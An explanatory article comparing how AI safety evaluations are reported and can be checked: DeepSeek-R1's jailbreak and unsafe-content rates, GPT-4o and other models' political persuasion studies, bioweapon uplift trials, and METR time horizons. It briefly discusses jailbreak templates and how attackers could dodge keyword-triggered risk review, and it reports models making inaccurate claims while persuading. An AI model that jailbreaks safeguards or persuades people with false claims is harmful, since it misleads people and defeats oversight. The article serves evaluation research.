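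Readers can reproduce R1's reported unsafe rate of 25.2% on direct questions by weighting its rates in the four broad categories by the number of subjects in each. They can't check much else, because DeepSeek's list of released material includes weights, inference code (the software that runs the model) and a data sample, but not the in-house questions, the jailbreak templates or item-level results. The paper's main capability tables mark which differences are statistically significant, but its safety tables don't, so the gap between R1's 25.2% and GPT-4o's 22.0%, for example, could be due to chance.

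### Nature's argument and a critic's reply

Nature's editorial urges other companies to submit their models too. It argues that a technical report sends information one way, while peer review lets outside experts ask questions under an independent editor. It adds that developers who test their own models can choose benchmarks that make them look good, and that reviewers can challenge those choices.

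The R1 paper supports the first argument well, because the public might never have seen the 85.9% figure without the reviewers. Tunstall makes a similar point in Scientific American, welcoming the precedent and warning that judging whether a system is risky becomes very hard if companies don't share much of this process.

The paper is weaker support for the second argument. The reviewers got DeepSeek to add tests, but DeepSeek chose which ones. They all measure whether R1 produces unsafe content, not whether its answers would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, which is the danger the leading American companies' safety policies focus on.

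A researcher in AI governance published a critical review of the paper in another journal, Discover Artificial Intelligence, and explained why in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The main criticism is that the paper omits where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected them, and whether they raise copyright problems. The researcher compares this to reporting a chemistry experiment without naming the reagents. The criticism is valid, but it applies to nearly every leading model, including those that were never submitted to a journal.

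The complaint about safety is less clear. The review's abstract lists "limited safety evaluations" among the paper's faults, but in their own account the critic calls the safety evaluation "very thorough" but static, meaning that it can't show what a determined attacker would come up with. Both descriptions are partly fair. The critic's account doesn't mention that DeepSeek tested jailbreaks. However, those tests used a fixed set of templates, while a real attacker would keep changing the prompt until something worked.

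This hardly matters for the downloadable model, since fixed templates already succeeded 85.9% of the time. It matters much more for DeepSeek's own service, where the 4.3% success rate could be far too low if attackers learned to avoid the keywords that trigger the risk review.

The critic wants journals to require structured documentation of training data, ethics review by people from several disciplines, and independent audits. Of the three, only the audits would address the fact that DeepSeek designed, ran and graded its own tests.

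### What reviewers normally don't do

Reviewers seldom rerun experiments, and they can't rerun those on an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. They also can't see tests that were left out of the paper. If a company runs ten safety tests and reports only the six with good results, the paper can look complete to every reviewer.

R1 was unusual because its weights were already public. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that DeepSeek offered its models to outside scientists before publication so they could check the results, which it calls rare for an AI company. Reviewers of a closed model would have had to accept the scores largely on trust.

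Reviewers can also miss errors in plain sight. At least three statements in DeepSeek's supplement don't fit the tables next to them:

- It praises R1's handling of questions about illegal activity as exceptionally good. Without risk control, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of them, the highest rate of any model in the table. The praise makes sense only for the version with risk control, at 6.6%.
- It concludes that open models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks than closed ones. This is true of DeepSeek's models, but Qwen2.5, which is also open, did slightly better than the closed GPT-4o.
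- It claims that refusals rose for every model under jailbreaks. Without risk control, R1's fell from 5.6% to 1.9%.

None of these mistakes changes a number, and a careful reader can catch them because DeepSeek printed the tables. According to the supplement's cover page, Nature published it unedited, so the journal's staff would not have corrected the wording.

How much readers can infer from a paper's acceptance is a separate question. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, call the usefulness of peer review contentious. Some of the best evidence comes from machine-learning conferences, which review thousands of papers at once to a fixed deadline. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest, gave 882 submissions to two separate committees, which made different decisions on 23% of them.

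Two committees will often agree simply by rejecting the same paper, because most submissions fail. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If both had picked at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or about 35%. They actually disagreed on 23%, which is better than chance, but not by a wide margin. In about half of those cases, or 11.5% of all the papers, only the first committee accepted the paper, so the second turned down roughly half of the first one's choices.

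The experiment measured agreement about which papers to accept, a judgment that depends on taste and novelty as well as correctness. It doesn't show how often reviewers miss a faulty safety test. Journal reviewers also have time to ask several rounds of questions, which is how DeepSeek's safety report came about. Still, readers learn more from seeing the reviewers' objections than from knowing only that a paper passed review.

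*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers should see more of the evidence. Authors would list every safety claim in a paper along with the material needed to check it. To check a refusal rate on HarmBench, for instance, reviewers would need the prompts, the grader's instructions, the scoring rules and the exact model version. If publishing the material would be dangerous, a confidential panel would examine it. If that were impossible too, the authors could mention the result but couldn't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

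Such a rule would probably have required DeepSeek to show somebody its 1,120 questions. But it would apply only to companies that submit papers, and a company that finds it too demanding can publish a system card instead.

### Eight months from preprint to publication

DeepSeek posted the R1 preprint on 22 January 2025, and Nature published the peer-reviewed paper 34 weeks later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in 2026 that the leading model on its capabilities index keeps first place for a median of about seven weeks, about a fifth of that time. DeepSeek had released an updated R1 in May, before the paper came out.

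The delay is worse for safety tests than for most research, because people need the results before they use the model. DeepSeek took four of its six public benchmark scores from an independent website in April, three months after releasing R1, so those results can't have informed the decision to release it. DeepSeek may have run other tests beforehand, but the preprint reported none. A company can patch or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

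Other researchers reported safety problems much sooner. In February 2025, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), from the telecoms company China Unicom, described significant safety deficiencies in DeepSeek's models in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. They cited a still earlier test by Robust Intelligence, a security firm owned by Cisco, in which R1 had complied with every harmful prompt. These researchers needed only the public model, not a journal or DeepSeek's cooperation. Seven months later, peer review added DeepSeek's own confirmation of the weakness, with comparisons to its rivals and a description of the risk-control system that outsiders could not have written.

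Peer review doesn't seem to have changed DeepSeek's safety reporting, at least at first. The report accompanying its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, didn't mention any safety evaluations, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Transformer acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing them, and that V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. It still called skipping such tests extremely irresponsible, because safeguards on a downloadable model are trivial to remove.

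## Persuasion as measured in an OpenAI system card and in a paper in Science

DeepSeek's preprint and Nature paper both described the company's own model. On political persuasion, readers can compare a company's account with an outside one. OpenAI tested how well GPT-4o could change people's political opinions and reported the results in a few paragraphs of a system card. Academic and government researchers later studied the same question more broadly in a paper in Science, and GPT-4o was one of the models they tested.

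### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o

OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* on 8 August 2024, about three months after it released the text version of the model. At the time, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, covered four categories: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model rated "high" in any category could not be released until safeguards lowered the rating to "medium".

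For the text test, GPT-4o wrote articles and chatted with participants about selected political topics. OpenAI compared the effect on participants' opinions with that of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it beat them in three of twelve instances.

Those three wins are hard to interpret because the card's text doesn't explain what an instance was or what counted as beating the professionals. If any higher average counted, two equally good writers would each win about six times, so three wins would suggest that GPT-4o was the weaker writer. If OpenAI counted only statistically significant wins, chance alone would rarely produce three, so GPT-4o was probably better in some cases.

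OpenAI changed the method for the voice test. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race and measured shifts in their hypothetical party preference. Some heard a recorded clip of GPT-4o or a human, and others had a spoken conversation with one or the other. GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a human.

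OpenAI measured the effect again after a week and reported 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips. In the text, OpenAI doesn't say whether these are percentage points or, like the earlier figures, shares of the human effect. It also doesn't give the human results after a week, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4o's effect faded any faster than a person's.

OpenAI then rated these findings against thresholds it had set in advance, placing voice at "low" risk and text just inside "medium". Its Safety Advisory Group recommended rating persuasion "borderline medium" and the other three categories "low". Under the framework, a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, so GPT-4o was rated "medium" overall.

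Someone who saw only that label could not tell that it came from persuasion alone, and only from the text test. But the rule suited the decision OpenAI had to make, since averaging the four categories could have hidden one dangerous result. The borderline call did not affect the release, because only a "high" rating would have delayed it.

Outsiders can't recompute the label because the card's text omits the thresholds, the number of people in the text test, the prompts and the professional articles. Even if OpenAI had printed the thresholds, a reader would need the participants' ratings to check GPT-4o's results against them.

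In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, which no longer called for a persuasion rating for each new model. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk in other ways, including its ban on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

### The study in Science

In December 2025, Science published the outside study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from AISI, the University of Oxford, the London School of Economics (LSE) and several American universities, tested 19 models on 707 political issues. They originally reported 76,977 participants. Science corrected that figure in February 2026, so the journal's reviewers had missed an error in a basic number.

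The team's July 2025 preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, explains the method in detail. British adults from an online panel rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model and rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the model to persuade participants of the position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. The effect is the difference between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

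For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the effect was 8.6 points. The researchers also measured how much various changes added:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A reward model added to open Llama models | 2.3 |
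| A reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second AI model, the reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most convincing.

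These gains look larger in the paper's abstract, which gives them as relative increases of up to 51% for training methods and up to 27% for instructions. The 27% is the rise from 8.34 to 10.60 points when the researchers told models to use facts. The 51% appears to come from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which went from about 6 points to about 9 with the reward model. On commercial models, the same technique added 0.63 points to an average of 9.8, or only about 6%.

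In the study, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 factual claims from the models' messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim for accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. For the March version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it had instructions to use facts, compared with 78% when it used other strategies.

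False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A likelier explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce a lot of facts runs out of true ones.

The accuracy figures depend heavily on the AI fact-checker. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages, and their ratings correlated closely with the AI's (*r* = 0.84), so the AI ranked the messages in roughly the same order as the professionals did. But an AI that scored every claim 15 points too low would get the same correlation and would count too many claims as inaccurate. All 198 messages also came from one version of GPT-4o.

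Results for the same model could differ a lot between the paper's three experiments. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to use facts, 56% of its claims were accurate in the second experiment and 72% in the third. The finding that GPT-4.5 was less accurate than GPT-3.5, a much older model, comes from the second experiment.

### What the researchers released

Hackenburg and colleagues registered their experiments in advance on the Open Science Framework, a public website for research plans. They printed the models' instructions in a supplement and put what they call "all code and replication materials" in a public repository, along with a list of every issue. The quoted phrase leaves unclear whether the materials include the conversations.

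Readers can use the data and code to check figures that seem inconsistent. A manuscript of the Science paper in the LSE's repository, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, reports that conversation with GPT-4o had an effect 2.94 points larger than the 6.1 points from a written message, and describes this gain as 41%. But 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. One of the numbers may be a slip, or the 41% may come from a slightly different comparison. OpenAI's card gives GPT-4o's voice results only as percentages of the human effect, so a reader couldn't notice a mistake of this kind from its text.

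The manuscript reports the same main results as the preprint but is somewhat more careful. For example, it adds that the reward model's 2.3 points came on top of 7.3, and its abstract no longer describes the findings as "contrary to popular concerns".

### AI against expert human persuaders

The Science study had no human persuaders, so it couldn't answer OpenAI's original question of whether AI is more persuasive than people. Some of the same researchers addressed that question in a June 2026 preprint, which they have since revised.

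Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations. They didn't tell participants whether the other party was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, the AI models followed the fact-heavy strategy that had worked best in the *Science* study.

The models beat ordinary members of an online panel by 8.2 points and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

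The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool, which showed them how each of their earlier conversations had gone and what the AI would have written instead. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had produced 294 words in less than a second. Only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed did it tie with the coached debaters, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −1.7 to 1.6 points.

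The human persuaders couldn't paste in text or type while they waited for a reply. The researchers wanted to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and they acknowledge that these restrictions may have slowed people down. If speed is most of the AI's advantage, this is a serious limitation, because a real campaign worker can keep a file of prepared answers. The study only shows that AI beats experts who have to compose every message on the spot.

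The last experiment used real money. People talked to either an AI model or a canvasser from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A follow-up about four and a half months after the donation experiment found no detectable effect on giving. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance, but not this follow-up.

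The Science paper went through peer review, while the June paper and its revision are preprints. The preprint is clearer, however, about what is public. It states that the public data are enough to reproduce every reported result and that all the analysis code is available, but that the release includes only 24 example conversations because AISI's policy doesn't allow the rest to go to third parties.

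Hackenburg and colleagues give two reasons for this policy. Conversations often contain personal data, and anyone with both the conversations and the opinion scores could train a more persuasive model. The second danger is real, since the reward model in the Science study had already made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

Under this policy, outsiders can recompute the AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters and try different statistical assumptions, but the explanation for that lead is much harder for them to check. The researchers argue that the AI won by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 for the slowed-down version. An automated system counted those claims, and outsiders would need the conversations to recount them.

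### The two documents compared

| | GPT-4o system card | Science paper |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Support a decision about one model | Explain what makes AI persuasive |
| Models | GPT-4o, text and voice | 19 models, including two versions of GPT-4o |
| Participants | More than 3,800 for voice; number for text not in the card's text | 76,977 by the original count |
| Comparison | Human articles, clips and conversations | A control group; no human persuaders |
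| Main result | Text no better than professionals overall; voice weaker than humans | Effects in points, mostly with 95% confidence intervals |
| Later follow-up | After one week | After one month, when 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained |
| Accuracy of the arguments | Not covered in the persuasion section | 466,769 claims rated |
| Risk threshold | Set in advance, but not in the card's text | None |
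| Instructions to the model | Not in the card's text | In the supplement |
| Code and replication materials | None with the card | Public repository |
| Check before publication | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results | Reviewers for Science |

The paper is far easier to check, but the two documents served different purposes. OpenAI needed to know whether GPT-4o was dangerous enough to hold back. A rough test is enough for that if the model is well below the "high" threshold, and a comparison with human writers is arguably more useful than a comparison with no persuasion at all. A company can't learn from a result of 8.6 points whether a model gives propagandists anything they couldn't get by hiring a writer.

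The researchers wanted to make a general claim, so they had to test many models and show their working, which took time. They ran their experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, and the paper appeared about 16 months after OpenAI's card.

The card's disadvantage is that it describes a model at one moment, while the product keeps changing. OpenAI's "medium" rating dates from August 2024. By March 2025 a new version, still called GPT-4o, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025.

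## Trials of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology

The persuasion study in Science could include tens of thousands of people because each participant needed only a short online conversation. Testing whether an AI model helps people with dangerous biology takes days or weeks per participant, so the groups are small and chance has more influence on the result. Readers therefore need to know exactly how many people took part and how many succeeded.

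An uplift trial compares two groups, one with a model's help and one without. The group without it can usually use the internet, which Anthropic considers the most easily accessible alternative to AI. A model can outscore virologists on exam questions and still add little to what a beginner could find by searching.

Few developers publish trials like this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. (The list seems to cover only recent models, since OpenAI published a text-based study with human participants in January 2024.)

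### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The trial involved no laboratory work.

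| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

The uplift is the assisted group's average divided by the internet group's average. Anthropic had concluded that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5× or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×, which Anthropic thought was too close to the lower threshold to rule out the danger. This result was one reason for the stronger protections mentioned earlier.

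That caution was reasonable given how uncertain the 2.53× estimate is. The card's description of the trial doesn't explain the ± figures. If they are standard deviations (a measure of how much participants differed) and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift is roughly 1.8× to 3.6×. If they are 95% margins of error on the averages, it is roughly 1.4× to 4.4×. Both intervals include the 2.8× threshold, so the trial couldn't show whether Opus 4 was above or below it.

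No result could have met the upper threshold, because the internet group averaged 25% and a perfect score from everyone with Claude would have produced an uplift of only 4×. Anthropic also set an alternative upper threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, no result could have met it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

The card omits the exact group sizes, the individual scores and the rubric. It also doesn't mention whether Anthropic assigned people to groups at random or whether the graders knew which plans came from people with access to Claude. Graders who expect AI to help might score those plans more generously.

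Anthropic acknowledges in the card that it keeps some biological results and thresholds secret, though it shares its complete assessment with outside testers. There is good reason to withhold a rubric for a good weapons plan, since it could help someone write such a plan, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of participants.

### The trials for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. *Section 2*, part of an online guide to the card, summarises the results. In the first trial, participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the second trial, graders judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

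These averages suggest that Mythos Preview was more useful than its predecessors. But participants with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those with the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 might be worse at this task, or the groups might have been small enough for a few weak participants to explain the gap. Readers would need the group sizes and the spread of the results to tell which.

Readers also cannot tell from these figures how far Anthropic's models had advanced since Opus 4, because the 2.53× is a ratio of scores on a weapons plan and the 4.3 is a count of errors in a different task.

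### A trial in a real laboratory

Causing harm with biology takes manual skill and judgement in the laboratory, as well as a good written plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work.

Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions.

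The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from. A participant passed the main test by completing all three core tasks.

| Task | With AI (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing cells (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
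| Measuring genetic material | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main test and better on four of the five separate tasks. Errors recorded in the chat logs help explain why it didn't do better on the fifth. The models could give step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often made mistakes when asked which DNA fragments and materials to use. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

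The AI group in this trial could use Opus 4, the model that raised scores on a written plan by 2.53× in Anthropic's planning trial, but did no better than the internet group on the main laboratory test. The two results aren't directly comparable, because participants chose their own models and Claude produced only about a quarter of the text generated. Still, they suggest that Anthropic was right to call its planning trial a much weaker stand-in for a real attempt.

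### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no effect"

Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on the main test, meaning that chance alone could easily produce a gap like the one they saw. AI may still have made a difference, and a confidence interval shows how large an effect the trial could have missed.

The counts follow from the percentages, since 5.2% of 77 is four people and 6.6% of 76 is five. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if someone repeated the trial:

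difference = 4/77 − 5/76 = −1.4 percentage points

standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) = 3.8 points

95% interval = −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −8.8 to 6.1 points

This simple formula is unreliable with so few successes. Hong and colleagues used Newcombe's method, which works better here, and got an interval of −9.9 to 6.9 points.

An increase of 6.9 points would take the success rate from 6.6% to 13.5%, so the result is compatible with AI roughly doubling a beginner's chance of success, and also with AI making success much less likely. If one more person in the AI group had succeeded, the two groups' success rates would have been nearly equal. Hong and colleagues write at one point that AI "did not improve" completion, but they immediately add that the small number of successes limits what the result can show.

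The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They estimate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time.

Still, the trial can rule out some large effects. In a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and skilled forecasters predicted the results. Hong and colleagues report the forecast as 12% without AI and 27% with it. That 15-point gap is far above the interval's upper limit of 6.9 points.

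However, the forecasters may have been right about AI's relative effect. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which falls within the 95% interval for that ratio (0.24 to 2.62). Their clearest mistake was overestimating how well beginners would do, both with and without AI.

### The later estimate of 1.4 times

The main test uses little of the information in the trial, because a participant who completed two core tasks counts the same as one who gave up on the first day. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model started from mild assumptions about plausible effects and updated them with the data, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participant skill.

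The model estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

The 2.62 is easy to misread because it is also, apparently by coincidence, the upper limit of the ratio on the main test. The two intervals describe different things. The 1.4 describes a single task, so it is weak evidence about success in a complete project.

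The evidence that AI gave some help is stronger in the Bayesian analysis than in the main test, but Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing the results. They compared four statistical models, and all gave broadly similar overall estimates, so the estimate of 1.4 is less likely to depend on a convenient choice of model.

### When nobody succeeds

According to the Opus 4 card, every participant's plan in the planning trial had at least one critical failure. This result doesn't show how often people using Claude would produce a plan without such failures if many more of them tried.

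If each person succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* people succeeds is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest plausible *p* is the one that makes this chance 5%. For large groups, this value is about 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. If none of 100 people succeeds, for example, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%.

For very small groups, the rule overstates the limit, so solving the equation exactly is better. With no successes among 10 people, the limit is 26%, and with none among 8, it is 31%. Even if one in four people with Opus 4 could have written a plan without a critical failure, a group this small could still have contained none of them.

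This calculation is possible because the card gives an approximate group size. The Mythos Preview result, that nobody produced a complete protocol, can't be interpreted this way without the number of people who tried. The limit would be 26% for 10 participants and 3% for 100, and a policymaker might respond very differently to each.

The interval for a difference also depends on the number of participants, so readers can't tell from percentages alone whether a trial found strong evidence against a large effect or was too small to detect one. If Hong and colleagues had reported only 5.2% and 6.6%, those percentages could have come from a trial ten times as large, with 40 successes among 770 people and 50 among 760. The interval for that larger trial would be about −3.7 to 1.0 points, which would rule out a doubling.

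### Choosing the main result in advance

Researchers who measure many outcomes can mislead readers by picking the most striking result and presenting it as what the trial was designed to test. If AI has no effect on any of six unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

Hong and colleagues had this opportunity. Their main results include 12 significance tests, with six outcomes each tested for all participants and again for those who attended nearly every session. The only significant difference was in growing cells, where 80% of regular attenders in the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% in the internet group. Another team might have led with that result and mentioned the core tasks further down.

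They couldn't do this unnoticed because they had registered the main outcome, or primary endpoint, on the public website AsPredicted before the trial began, and anyone can compare the registration with the paper. They registered a full statistical plan during the trial, before the analysts knew who had used AI.

The researchers made two changes to their registered plan. After the trial, they lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received too little material to reach it. This affected the main test, since producing the virus was one of the three core tasks. They also replaced the planned significance test with one better suited to small counts. They made both changes before they knew which results belonged to which group, so they couldn't choose them to favour either group, and they disclosed both in the paper.

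A smaller example shows why the timing matters. The paper reports that the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps within the tasks. But ten people in each group reached the registered halfway mark for producing the virus, so neither group led there. The 22-step analysis used a lower mark at that point, which put the AI group ahead. The difference is tiny and probably wasn't meant to mislead. The 21 leads also overlap heavily, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

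The Opus 4 card doesn't mention any registration of the planning trial. It gives thresholds but doesn't say when Anthropic set them. It also says Deloitte updated its rubric and used the new version to rescore the trial of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rescoring makes the comparison between models fairer, but outsiders can't see what changed in the rubric or why.

### Who ran the trial and what they released

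Active Site, a research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the laboratory trial. Its funding came from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that brings together major AI developers, and from two philanthropic organizations, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies helped with its design and operations.

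According to the paper, the funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run. However, a ten-person advisory board had to authorise publication, and the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on it. Those two couldn't have blocked the paper on their own in a simple majority vote, but the arrangement gave the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some say in whether the result was published.

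Hong and colleagues published their registration documents, their analysis code and the program that assigned people to groups. Their data statement lists the planning documents but no individual results or chat logs. Readers can still recover the counts and recompute the main tests from the paper alone, but they would need the chat logs to check why the AI group struggled to assemble DNA.

| | Planning trial in the Opus 4 card | Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues |
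|---|---|---|
| Participants | Groups of 8 to 10, exact sizes omitted | 77 with AI, 76 without |
| Time | Up to two days | Up to 39 four-hour sessions |
| Scoring | Detailed rubric, not in the card | Pass marks printed in the paper |
| Did graders know the groups? | Not stated | No |
| Main result | 63% with Opus 4, 25% without | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Threshold for concern | 2.8× and 5× | None |
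| Registration | None mentioned | Before the trial began |
| Peer review | None | None known |

Hong and colleagues' paper is a preprint that no journal appears to have published. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, nevertheless counts it among the most rigorous studies of the subject so far. The paper is much easier to check than the card, but not because of peer review. A company could add the exact group sizes and individual scores to a card in one short table, and STREAM, a reporting standard for such tests, is meant to encourage that sort of detail.

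The card includes a threshold, but Hong and colleagues don't say in their paper how much uplift would be dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its forecasters a related question, and they thought an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

### The age of the models

Trials in system cards have the usual advantage of covering new models. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026, when Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6. Participants got GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 when those came out, but only in the last weeks of the trial. Newer models may help beginners more, and beginners may get better at using them. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

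Anthropic, by contrast, had its planning result for Opus 4 in time to decide how to release the model, a month before the laboratory trial began. But even a trial reported in a summary card can use a slightly earlier version of the model than the one released. The Sonnet 4 trial did, and Anthropic thought that version was probably less capable than the final one.

One of the laboratory trial's organisers wrote in a post for METR (2026) that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out during the trial. The organiser proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check whether quicker tests are still reliable. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology questions. Finding people to run it was a greater obstacle than the cost, because it took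 a team of four more than a year.

Under this proposal, companies would sometimes learn only months after releasing a model that it was dangerous. The organiser considers that tolerable when the company can still tighten the safeguards and misuse is unlikely in the meantime. The proposal wouldn't work for a downloadable model like DeepSeek-R1.

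## METR's time horizons and what outsiders did with the published data

Hong and colleagues released their analysis code but not their participants' individual results. METR releases both for its best-known measurement, the time horizon. It keeps most of the test tasks private to keep them out of models' training data. Outsiders can therefore redo METR's analysis almost any way they like, but they can't rerun most of the test.

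### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can do, not how long the model can work. Models usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

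The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, whose tasks take people from about a minute to about 30 hours. Another 66 come from SWAA, which METR wrote to cover tasks that take a few seconds, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that take people at least eight hours.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) If no attempt succeeded, a researcher estimates the length. Each model makes about six to eight attempts at each task, and each attempt passes or fails.

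METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed results most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

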